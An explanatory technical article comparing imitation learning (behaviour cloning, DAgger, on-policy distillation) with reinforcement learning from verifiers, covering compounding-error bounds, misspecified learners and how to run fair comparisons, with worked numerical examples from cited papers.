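# When reinforcement from a verifier can exceed imitation of the best available demonstrator

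## What is being compared with what

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a model to act. In imitation learning, someone who can already do the task supplies examples, and training pushes the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more common. Engineers were using imitation to steer vehicles in the 1980s. Developers of large language models now use both methods, usually imitation first and then reinforcement. The question is when reinforcement produces better behaviour than imitation, and when it produces better behaviour than the people or models who supplied the examples, which is harder.

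Suppose a company wants a language model to solve competition maths problems, and has ten thousand problems with an answer key. It can pay a strong solver to write out full solutions and train the model to predict them. Or it can let the model try each problem several times, then use a small program to compare each final answer with the key.

The solver is the demonstrator, the person or model whose behaviour supplies the training examples. The model in training is the learner. When the demonstrator is a model, the two are usually called teacher and student. The answer-checking program is a verifier, which is anything that scores a finished attempt. Some verifiers are exact, like this one or the unit tests that a piece of code must pass. Others are reward models, which learn to score answers by training on human comparisons between answers or on labels of correct and incorrect.

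A reward model scores an attempt, while a value function estimates, from a partial solution, how much reward is still to come if a particular policy writes the rest. The two are easy to confuse because both are learned and both output numbers. If the learner has set a problem up well but usually makes mistakes in the algebra that follows, the value at that point is low for this learner and would be higher for a more careful one. As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the targets for a value function therefore change as the policy changes, while those for a reward model trained on correct/incorrect labels stay fixed.

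A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the situation is the problem plus everything written so far. The horizon, H, is the number of tokens in one attempt. Some authors treat the whole answer as a single action, which makes the horizon 1, but counting individual tokens matters when early mistakes can spoil later steps.

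To compare policies one needs a single number for each. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use the standard one, the expected total reward when policy π does the acting:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big]$$

In the maths example, every token earns zero except the last, which earns 1 if the final answer is right. So J(π) is the share of problems that the policy solves in one attempt. J refers to true correctness. A verifier's score measures J, and with a reward model the two can differ.

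### The two objectives

Behaviour cloning is the plainest form of imitation: supervised training to predict the demonstrator's recorded actions. With language models it goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where x is a problem, y the solver's written solution, D the collection of such pairs, and θ the learner's adjustable parameters. The formula goes through the solution token by token and looks up the probability that the learner gave to the token the solver actually wrote. A token to which the learner gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Correctness appears nowhere. If the solver drops a minus sign in line three, training pushes the learner to drop it too.

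Lambert shows that minimising this loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrator's distribution to the learner's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are identical. So a flexible enough learner with unlimited examples would end up reproducing the demonstrator's habits, good and bad.

The reinforcement objective starts from the learner's own writing:

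$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score R that the verifier gives to solutions the learner writes. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from a reference model, which is normally the learner before reinforcement began. The penalty keeps training stable and limits how far the learner can exploit a verifier's mistakes. Lambert reports that many recent reasoning models are trained without it, partly because the rewards in that kind of training leave less to exploit.

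How much β matters is easy to work out, because the best policy under this objective has a closed form: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply by exp(R/β), and rescale so that everything sums to one. Say the reference model gets a problem right 1% of the time and the score is 1 or 0. At β = 0.1 the ideal policy gets it right more than 99% of the time. At β = 1 it gets it right less than 3% of the time. (A real training run stops somewhere short of the ideal.)

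The same objective can be optimized with different algorithms. Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts at the same problem, often eight, and grades each by subtracting the group's mean score from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight are right, each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, each gets zero, so the group provides no learning signal.

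*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients of the cloning and reinforcement objectives. Both gradients act on the log-probability of a text, and apart from the KL term they differ only in who writes the text and how it is weighted. Cloning uses the demonstrator's texts, all weighted equally, while reinforcement uses the learner's own texts, weighted by their scores.

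### Three claims that run together

"Reinforcement works better than imitation" can mean at least three things. Here π_D is the solver, π_C is the clone, and π_R is the model trained by reinforcement.

- Reinforcement beats the copy: J(π_R) > J(π_C).
- Reinforcement beats the demonstrator: J(π_R) > J(π_D).
- Reinforcement gets further for the same outlay, whether one counts problems, computation or money.

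These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose that on a hundred fresh problems the solver gets 80 right, the clone 62 and the reinforced model 71. The reinforced model beats the clone by nine problems but is still nine short of the solver. Suppose also that the clone cost $2,000 in solver's fees and $100 in computing, while the reinforced model cost $6,000 in computing. If spending another $3,900 on written solutions, for a total of $6,000, would have raised the clone's score to 73, then reinforcement was also the worse buy, even though it beat the clone that the company actually trained.

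This sort of result is possible only in the gap between the clone's 62 and the solver's 80. If copying were perfect, beating the clone would also mean beating the demonstrator. Copying is seldom perfect, because examples are finite and small errors can build on one another. The theory of imitation studies this gap. Foster and colleagues measure a clone's shortfall as J(π_D) − J(π_C), and they stress that the demonstrator may be any policy, not necessarily an optimal one, so a clone with zero shortfall can still be poor at maths if the solver was.

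Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) give an example in *Select and Improve* of reinforcement outperforming a clone of the demonstrator. They fine-tuned a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 2,048 worked solutions to puzzles in modular arithmetic, each working at random either forwards from the start or backwards from the result. The resulting clone solved about 80% of new puzzles with two to five steps. Reinforcement on harder puzzles, with six to nine steps, then raised its accuracy on those to at least 95%. This is a large gain over the clone, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement can beat the demonstrator, because the sample solutions in the paper reach the right answer by either route and so leave no room for higher accuracy. Nor does it show that reinforcement is more efficient, because the reinforced model was the clone with additional training on more problems.

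### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In the arithmetic study, as in most published pipelines, reinforcement began from the clone, the model already trained by imitation. A developer can learn from such an experiment whether to add a reinforcement stage after imitation, but choosing between the two requires an experiment that starts both from the same model, before any training on the task.

A comparison also depends on the prompts, meaning the problems given to the learner, and on how many solutions to each one it trains on. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that this choice can decide the result. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. GRPO raised its average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem gave a lower score than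 GRPO, whether the solutions came from a larger model or from the GRPO-trained model. But GRPO had used eight attempts per problem. Fine-tuning nearly matched GRPO when its training set contained as many correct solutions per problem as GRPO had generated, about 39,000 in all. It matched GRPO when the set was as large as GRPO's total, about 138,000 solutions, including some 98,000 with wrong final answers.

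Hou and colleagues got fine-tuning to outperform GRPO with a mixture in which 90% of the solutions came from the GRPO-trained model. This is a good way to train a student, but it is weak evidence that reinforcement could have been skipped, since the main teacher was itself trained with reinforcement. The comparison matches the number of training solutions but leaves out the resources used to train the teacher.

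Compute is also hard to equalise, because two methods can match on one measure and differ greatly on another. In Chaudhry (2026), *Is it RL or Data?*, GRPO and a fine-tuning method each had 19,200 sampled attempts at the same hundred easy problems. Fine-tuning took 6,920 optimisation steps over 47 million tokens, and GRPO took 300 steps over 12 million. The right measure depends on what is scarce, so a company short of graphics processors would compare different figures from a company short of problems.

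Information is the hardest thing to hold fixed. A written solution shows the learner every step. A checker returns only one bit per attempt, right or wrong, but it can check as many attempts as the budget allows, and its answer key had to come from somewhere. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that a comparison of SFT with reinforcement is ill-defined unless it specifies where the demonstrations came from, and this seems right. The clone has benefited from a verifier if the company discarded the solver's wrong solutions before cloning, and the reinforced model has benefited from the demonstrator if the company trained a reward model on the solver's opinions of other people's work.

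A fair comparison also requires both methods to be working properly. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced a run of published results to two software bugs that had weakened the SFT baselines. The worse bug, in a widely used training library, let only the first slice of each batch reach the optimiser. Fixing both raised the SFT model's average from 48.3 to 54.0. Several papers had reported that blending imitation and reinforcement beat the ordinary sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement. With the bugs fixed, the ordinary sequence averaged 57.0 on maths tests, compared with 53.2 for the best published blend. Badly chosen settings also weakened baselines. One paper's learning rate, schedule and batch size lowered its baseline's score by 5.5 points.

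### Fine-tuning on the learner's own correct answers

Rejection sampling, also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, is a popular method that doesn't fit neatly on either side of the comparison. The learner writes many attempts at each problem, the verifier marks them, and the attempts that pass become the data for ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Papers often classify the method as SFT because it uses the behaviour-cloning loss unchanged.

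The loss is a poor guide to whether a method is imitation or reinforcement. Suppose a learner solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, and a checker keeps only the attempts that are correct, though not always for good reasons. Cloning those attempts aims at a better policy than the one that wrote them, and all of the improvement comes from the checker. In terms of the information it uses, rejection sampling therefore belongs with reinforcement. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the link explicit by writing SFT as reward-weighted training without the failures. Ordinary SFT is then the special case in which every example has a reward of 1 and the data do not depend on the learner. Leaving out the failures makes training stable, but it also holds the learner closer to the policy that produced the samples, so progress soon requires new ones.

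A study that reports "reinforcement beats SFT" may be comparing two sources of information, if the SFT examples came from the solver, or two ways of using the same verifier, if they were the learner's own checked answers. Li and Liu recommend SFT on the learner's own checked answers as the more appropriate baseline when reinforcement seems to have discovered something, since a supervised method can also use the rare successes that a verifier picks out.

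Chaudhry ran that baseline on a synthetic counting task, with a 4-billion-parameter model and no outside demonstrator. With the same problems, checker and number of attempts, GRPO led rejection sampling by 8.4 points on the easy problem set and 9.2 on a mixed one, even though only rejection sampling had its settings tuned, in a 27-run search. On a third set, of problems that the starting model solved only sometimes, GRPO led by 10.9 points. Letting rejection sampling draw new samples from the improved model, for three rounds in total, cut that lead by 3.2 points. The rest could come from learning from failures, from still fresher samples, or from a higher learning rate; the experiment does not separate these. Easy problems also dominated the rejection-sampling data, because the method kept every correct answer. Only 595 of the 7,961 solutions it kept from the mixed set were to hard problems,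 where GRPO made most of its gains. Chaudhry notes that earlier studies found rejection sampling performed close to GRPO when it drew fresh samples at every iteration.

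## Why a copy of the demonstrator can fall short of it

Behaviour cloning trains only on situations the demonstrator encountered. When the clone acts, its actions determine what it sees next, and a single mistake can take it somewhere no demonstration covered. The usual example is a cloned driving policy that drifts towards the edge of the road. The recordings come from a driver who stayed in the lane, so they contain little about steering back. Each mistake therefore makes another more likely. Researchers call this compounding error, and it is the oldest argument for expecting a copy to do worse than the demonstrator.

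### From one slip to H²

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation. Each step earns between 0 and 1. In the situations that the demonstrator visits, the clone picks a different action a share ε of the time. Over H steps, the chance that the clone slips at least once is at most εH. A slip can cost no more than the whole reward, which is at most H. So

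$$J(\pi_D) - J(\pi_C) \;\le\; \varepsilon H \cdot H = \varepsilon H^2$$

A finer calculation appears in Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. The first slip comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If the clone is completely lost from then on, it forfeits the remaining H−t+1 steps, and the average loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)$$

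With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the clone loses an average of 37.2 steps. It has a 63% chance of slipping at least once, and when it does, it loses 59 steps on average. If each slip affected only the step on which it happened, the average loss would be 100 × 0.01, or one step.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an intermediate case, an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence using its own previous output as input. The paper's formula for the number of mistakes describes a chain in which one slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip makes the outputs right again.

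| What a slip costs (ε = 0.01) | Average loss, H = 100 | Average loss, H = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Every remaining step | 37.2 | 114.3 |
| Every step until the next slip | 28.7 | 75.9 |
| One step | 1.0 | 2.0 |

At lower slip rates, the loss grows almost exactly with the square of the horizon. With one slip in 10,000 steps, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 raises the loss in the top row from 0.5 steps to 2.0.

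A developer who tested these clones on held-out demonstrations would measure 99% agreement with the demonstrator in every row. The loss function can't tell them apart, because it never looks at what happens after a slip. (Interactive imitation, in which the demonstrator also labels situations the learner has reached by itself, tries to supply that information.)

### Why more demonstrations may not remove the H²

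The derivation assumes a slip rate ε, but ε should fall as the number of demonstrations grows. It also leaves open whether a real clone would slip at all. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, cloning from a single demonstration gives a perfect copy. The example therefore shows only how much a policy can lose if it slips at rate ε.

Rajaraman and colleagues therefore ask how the loss depends on the number of demonstrations, N. They study tasks with few enough situations to list, |S| in total, and let the right action depend on the step as well as the situation. A clone can copy the demonstrator exactly in any situation and step that the demonstrations cover, but has to guess in the rest. The uncovered cases make up a fraction of order |S|/N of those the demonstrator encounters. Substituting this fraction for ε gives a loss of order |S|H²/N.

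No learner can improve on this rate in every such task. The proof uses a task in which the demonstrator's action earns a point and leads to a new situation drawn at random, while any other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. Some situations are so rare that N demonstrations will often miss them. Suppose there are fifty rare situations, each with a 1 in 1,001 chance of coming up at any step, plus one common situation. There are two possible actions, and the clone trains on a thousand demonstrations of a hundred steps each. For any given step, the demonstrations will have missed about 37% of the rare situations. The clone therefore meets an unrecorded situation 1.8% of the time and guesses wrong in half of those cases. With this 0.9% chance of error at each step, it loses on average 35 of the 100 points the demonstrator would earn.

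Letting the learner query the demonstrator during its attempts does not improve the rate, because a learner that leaves the demonstrator's path enters the dead end and learns nothing more. Knowing in advance where every action leads reduces the loss to order |S|H^1.5/N.

### How the horizon can drop out

Foster and colleagues reach a much more favourable bound for the same plain cloning. They assume that the demonstrator is deterministic, that the learner's class of possible policies, Π, contains the demonstrator's policy, and that training minimises the log loss given earlier. With n demonstrations, and with R for the largest possible total reward, the clone's shortfall (its regret, in the literature) is of order

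$$J(\pi_D) - J(\pi_C) \;\lesssim\; \frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

The argument is simplest when every policy in the class is deterministic. If a wrong policy departs from the demonstrator somewhere in a share p of attempts, each demonstration has a chance p of containing an action to which that policy gives probability zero, which makes its log loss infinite. The policy matches all n demonstrations with probability (1−p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). There are at most |Π| such policies, so the chance that any of them matches all n demonstrations is at most |Π|e^(−pn). That falls below a small number δ once p exceeds log(|Π|/δ)/n. So with probability 1−δ, the clone departs from the demonstrator in no more than that share of attempts, and each such attempt loses at most R in reward.

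In the maths example, R is 1 because only the final answer earns a reward. With ten thousand written solutions and a class of 10^100 policies, the loss is at most 2.3% of problems, with 99% confidence. This bound is the same whether the solutions are a hundred tokens long or ten thousand.

The bound can't predict the accuracy of real networks. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has so many possible settings that the same formula gives a "share of problems" in the millions, when a share can't exceed 1. The bound is still useful for showing how the loss scales with length.

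Both papers can be right because log|Π| can itself grow with H. If the demonstrator may follow a different rule at every step, as Rajaraman and colleagues allow, there are |A|^(|S|H) deterministic policies, where |A| is the number of actions, so log|Π| = |S|H·log|A|. With R = H, the bound becomes |S|H²·log|A|/n, which is quadratic in H. Sharing parameters across steps removes the extra factor of H. A hundred-step demonstration then gives a hundred examples of one rule, instead of one example of each of a hundred rules, so the slip rate ε falls roughly as 1/H. Any H that remains comes from R, because if every step earns reward, there is more reward to lose on a longer task.

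Foster and colleagues tested this by cloning demonstrators at different horizons on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. Regret did not grow with the horizon on Walker2d and fell slightly on BeamRider, as the bound predicts when total reward stays on a fixed scale. But two simulated environments can't establish how often the assumptions hold elsewhere. The assumption that the learner can represent the demonstrator seems especially doubtful when a small model copies a large one.

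### Learners that cannot represent the demonstrator

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study misspecification, the case where Π does not contain the demonstrator's policy. One of their examples is training a weaker student on a powerful teacher's output. They measure the distance between the clone's distribution over whole attempts and the demonstrator's. They find tasks in which some policy in Π is within a small distance d of the demonstrator, but cloning settles on one about H·d away, even with unlimited demonstrations.

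An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher solves every problem, with no variation, in 1,000 tokens, and a student is capable of only two policies:

- Policy A copies the teacher exactly on 999 problems in 1,000. On the other one it is hopeless, and gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 0.01.
- Policy B copies every token of every solution except for one crucial token, to which it gives a probability of 0.05. Missing that token ruins the solution.

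A's average log loss per solution is 0.001 × 1,000 × 4.6, or 4.6, and B's is 3.0. Cloning therefore selects B, which solves one problem in twenty, over A, which solves nearly all of them. If the solutions were 100 tokens long, A's loss would be 0.46 and cloning would select A. A's loss grows with length because log loss counts every token of a solution A fails on, although each failure is only one unsolved problem. A verifier that graded both policies' own attempts would score A higher at either length.

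Rohatgi and colleagues show that the demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this. An estimator that compares policies on whole attempts, and limits how much any one attempt can count, gets within a constant factor of the best available policy. But it must search over pairs of policies, which is impractical for large models. Methods that add up a loss for each token can't avoid a factor of order H in the worst case, although the proof relies on separate parameters for each position and on an extremely small mismatch. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they also prove that no efficient algorithm can do much better in general for a simplified class of language models.

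A constant factor is also of little use when the best available policy looks nothing like the demonstrator. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study this kind of mismatch in robotics. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot must get through a maze where a barrier blocks the demonstrator's route. Similarly, a humanoid robot that can't jump like a basketball player would do better to learn a layup than to keep failing at a dunk, but it won't learn that from footage of dunks.

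Such a learner has to make some mistakes, so it needs to know which ones do the most harm. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that it can learn this only by acting in the environment. Their algorithm learns a reward function from the demonstrations, then trains the policy by reinforcement against it, starting attempts from recorded situations. The part of the loss that comes from the learner's own limits is then at most H times a measure of how far its best available improvements fall short of the best possible ones. If that measure stays small as tasks get longer, the loss grows in proportion to H rather than H². Without a condition of this kind, the number of trials needed can grow exponentially with H, even when the learner interacts with the environment and can ask the demonstrator to rate any action.

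### Demonstrators who vary, and actions on a continuous scale

Foster and colleagues' bound also weakens when the demonstrator is stochastic, meaning that it can act differently in the same situation. Suppose the solver uses each of two methods half the time on some type of problem, and only one of them works. After a hundred solutions to such problems, the clone's estimate of how often the solver uses the working method will typically be off by five percentage points. Such errors shrink as 1/√n, much more slowly than the 1/n of the deterministic case. With 10^100 policies and ten thousand solutions, the general guarantee that Rohatgi and colleagues restate allows a loss of 22 percentage points, compared with the 2.3 above.

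This requires more data, but it does not bring back the dependence on the horizon. The estimate is also as likely to err towards the working method as towards the other one. These errors largely cancel when averaged over possible sets of demonstrations, and Rajaraman and colleagues show that the expected loss is nearly as small with a stochastic demonstrator as with a deterministic one. Some clones will even beat their demonstrator by luck.

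Continuous actions are a more serious problem. A learner can match a demonstrator's token exactly, but it will almost never match a steering angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a function on an interval that can't change faster than its input. From n exact samples, a learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n, yet it will almost never hit the exact value at a new point. In the H² bound, ε is then 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Foster and colleagues' result also fails here because it relies on matching actions exactly.

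A clone's small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which any smooth, deterministic clone can have an error about 1.05^H times the error achievable on the demonstrations, up to a cap. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The demonstrator in these tasks is also smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances would die away without any control input.

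The proof sets up two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's control stabilises its own system but destabilises the other, and the recordings are not enough to show which system the learner is in. Applying no control would be safe in both systems, but it would imitate the demonstrator poorly. In the paper's simulation, random control inputs and no control both produced larger errors than the learned policies at first, but eventually outperformed every one of them.

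This result is a worst case. Foster and colleagues saw no growth in error with the horizon in Walker2d, even though it has continuous actions. In the simulation, policies that committed to several actions at a time, or sampled actions from a more flexible distribution, reduced the error. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations remove the problem.

The exponential bound also covers learners that see a reward for each recorded action, so adding scores to old recordings is not enough to avoid it. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learners, these learners cannot act in the system and see what happens.

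### Whether language models can recover from a slip

Language models avoid some of these difficulties because tokens are discrete, which makes exact matches possible, and because the model applies the same parameters at every position. But Rohatgi and colleagues note that some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have speculated that accumulating errors fundamentally limit models that write one token at a time.

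The simplest version of that argument multiplies probabilities. If a model slips once in every thousand tokens and any slip is fatal, it completes a thousand-token solution correctly 37% of the time. Both premises are questionable. Foster and colleagues show that the slip rate need not stay fixed as the training solutions get longer. And a slip in a written solution isn't always fatal, because the model can notice the error and correct it later. If it repairs nine slips in ten, its success rate rises from 37% to 90%, even though it slips just as often. Many departures from the demonstrator's text aren't slips at all, such as writing "so" instead of "therefore".

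Whether a clone makes such repairs depends partly on what it was trained on. If the solver handed in only clean solutions, the ten thousand examples contain no wrong line followed by a correction, and the clone has to rely on what it learned from other text. Its mistake also stays on the page and influences every later token. Recovery may be even harder for a model that sends commands to other software, because a correction on the next line won't restore a deleted file.

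Reinforcement trains on these situations. Suppose that in eight attempts at a problem the learner drops a minus sign four times, and in one of those four it notices and fixes the error. The checker passes that attempt and fails the other three, so training makes the correction more likely, even though no demonstration contained one. How much a real model gains from this depends on how often it already recovers, and none of the theorems gives that rate. Without it, we can't tell how much of a clone's shortfall comes from compounding errors and how much from never having learned the right step.

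Compounding error is therefore a good reason to expect reinforcement to beat the copy, especially on long tasks, with weak students, and where actions are continuous. Removing that error would only bring the copy level with the demonstrator, so we would need another reason to expect reinforcement to beat the demonstrator.

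## Asking the demonstrator about the learner's own mistakes

Interactive imitation, like reinforcement, trains a learner on the situations its own mistakes lead to, but it asks the demonstrator what to do in them. If this removes compounding error, a developer who only wants to match the demonstrator may not need a verifier.

### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues introduced the standard algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). It runs in rounds:

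1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner clones the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task. For every situation it reaches, the demonstrator names the action it would have taken.
3. The developer adds these labelled situations to the earlier data and retrains the learner on all of it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and at the end the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

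During step 2, the demonstrator may also take control for a share of the time that shrinks each round. Otherwise a poor early learner can fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a person supplying the steering on a track that floats in space. Training the clone on more of the person's laps did not make it fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds its learner never fell off.

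In Super Mario Bros. the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against one, a position the recordings did not cover. DAgger's learner got stuck too at first, but then the planner labelled those positions and the learner learned to get out of them.

### What one wrong action costs

How much the labels help depends on how well the demonstrator could still do after a wrong action. Foster and colleagues express this with the recoverability parameter:

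$$\mu = \max_{x,a,h}\Big[Q_h(x,\pi_D(x)) - Q_h(x,a)\Big]_+$$

Here Q_h(x, a) is the expected remaining reward if the learner takes action a in situation x at step h and the demonstrator acts from then on. So μ is the most expected reward that a single wrong action can lose when the demonstrator takes over immediately. μ is small for a car that has drifted slightly out of its lane. In the dead-end tasks of the previous section, μ is about H, because one wrong action loses all the remaining reward.

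Suppose that the learner departs from the demonstrator on a share ε of the steps in its own attempts. Now picture an attempt in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator finishes. At t = 0 the demonstrator does everything, and at t = H the learner does. Each time the handover moves one step later, only one more action passes to the learner, which costs at most μ and costs nothing if the two agree. Adding up the H moves gives

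$$J(\pi_D) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mu H \varepsilon$$

With H = 100, ε = 0.01 and μ = 2, the learner loses at most two points, compared with 37 for the clone that never recovers from a mistake. But ε is now measured on the situations the learner reaches, which may be more varied than the demonstrator's and harder to fit. Ross and colleagues' guarantee assumes that some policy in the learner's class can fit them.

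The bound also has a version in terms of data. If the demonstrator labels every step of n attempts, DAgger's shortfall is of order

$$J(\pi_D) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\mu H \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

DAgger's bound has μH where Foster and colleagues' bound for plain cloning has R, the largest possible total reward, so DAgger's guarantee is better only when μH is less than R. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and μ has to be below 1. In the maths example R is 1, so for a solution of 1,000 tokens DAgger's guarantee is better only if no single wrong token lowers the chance of success by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and few real tasks meet that condition.

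A cleverer interactive algorithm would not change this in general. Foster and colleagues prove that even when μ is 1, there are tasks with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies on which every algorithm, interactive or not, loses at least a constant times H/n. This could happen if each attempt has a 1/n chance of starting in a rare situation and staying there for all H steps, and the two candidate policies differ only in that situation. After n attempts, the learner has about a 37% chance of never having seen it. Asking the demonstrator questions doesn't help, because the learner can't choose where it starts.

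### Where interaction does help

That result covers policies that share parameters across steps, as language models do. If the demonstrator can follow a separate rule at each step, DAgger's bound improves to roughly μ·log|Π|/n, which beats cloning whenever μ is less than R. Foster and colleagues also give a two-step example, which they call somewhat contrived, where the demonstrator's first move follows a pattern that takes a huge number of examples to learn, but any first move is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger can ignore the pattern, which a clone has to learn, and learn the correction instead.

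The comparison also depends on whether we count attempts or labels. The bounds above are stated in attempts, each of which takes H labels. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labels. Their version of DAgger asks about one randomly chosen situation per attempt and then updates the learner. With N labels its shortfall is of order μH·log|Π|/N, so one label per attempt gives the same guarantee as H labels per attempt did in the earlier bounds. If an interactive label costs C times as much as a recorded action, interaction has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ. For a task with 100 points at stake and a μ of 5, that means well below 20.

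In simulations of four walking robots, with 1,000 steps per attempt, the interactive learner matched or beat the clone on several tasks with half as many labels. The advantage was smaller on the easier robots.

Interaction also helps when the demonstrator is noisy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a demonstrator that acts well except for a chance η of acting at random at each step. The learner's goal is to match the demonstrator without the noise. A random action in a recording sends everything after it off course. In the paper's test on adding 31 numbers, with η = 0.2, only about one in a thousand 31-step recordings would contain no random action. When the learner acts and asks the demonstrator only for advice, a random answer spoils one label but doesn't affect the rest of the attempt. Once η exceeds about 1/H, the number of recordings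 needed grows exponentially with H, while the number of rounds an interactive learner needs grows at most with H². This assumes that the learner knows the form of the noise, although a similar result holds without that knowledge if the noise-free demonstrator is deterministic and η is not too large.

An interactive learner can therefore outperform the demonstrator that answered its questions. The demonstrator makes some mistakes at random, and the learner can avoid those, but it can't correct a mistake that the demonstrator makes every time.

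### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. The student writes a whole solution. The teacher reads it and gives, at each position, the probabilities it would have assigned to the next token. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where s_t is the problem plus everything the student has written so far, and π_T is the teacher. This is the reverse KL divergence, with the student's distribution first. Behaviour cloning minimises the forward version, which penalises a student for giving too little probability to tokens that the teacher uses. The reverse version penalises it for giving probability to tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. A small student that can't learn all of a teacher's methods may therefore do well by settling on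 one of them.

Comparing the full vocabulary at every position is expensive. The common shortcut, which Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, scores only the token that the student wrote:

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

If the student gave the token it chose a probability of 0.3 and the teacher would have given it 0.9, the score is +1.1 and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, the score is −2.3 and training makes it less likely. DAgger would instead supply the teacher's own next action, whereas the shortcut gives no score to a good token that the student never tries.

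A solution of 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 scores from the teacher, whereas an answer checker returns one bit for the whole solution. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so if the student drops a minus sign, then corrects the mistake and gets the right answer, training reinforces both the mistake and the correction. The teacher can give a low score to the mistake alone, but its scores don't indicate whether the attempt succeeded.

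### When the teacher's advice misleads

Suppose a student has started a problem by listing cases, which the teacher would never do. From there, the student reaches the right answer 60% of the time if it keeps listing, but only 20% of the time if it switches to a substitution. It currently chooses each option half the time, so its overall success rate is 40%. The teacher is good at substitutions and would switch 90% of the time. If the student copies that preference and nothing else changes, its success rate falls to 24%.

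Xu and colleagues prove a general version. Let Q(s, a) be the student's chance of success if it writes token a after the text s and then finishes the solution by itself. Now move the student's next-token probabilities a small distance ϵ towards the teacher's, leaving all its later choices alone. The success rate changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[R]\,\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(A_t,\;Q(s,y_t)\big)$$

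If the teacher tends to put more probability on tokens after which this student does badly, the covariance is negative. The student then becomes more like the teacher but worse at the task.

The proposition assumes that the rest of the student's behaviour stays fixed, but in real training it changes. While the student learns to switch to substitutions, it also gets advice on how to carry them out, so the damage may be temporary. The damage seems more likely to last if the student is too small to learn the method. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) suggests that such students may do better if the teacher instead gives its estimate of how much reward each action leads to, because they could then look for equally good actions that they can perform.

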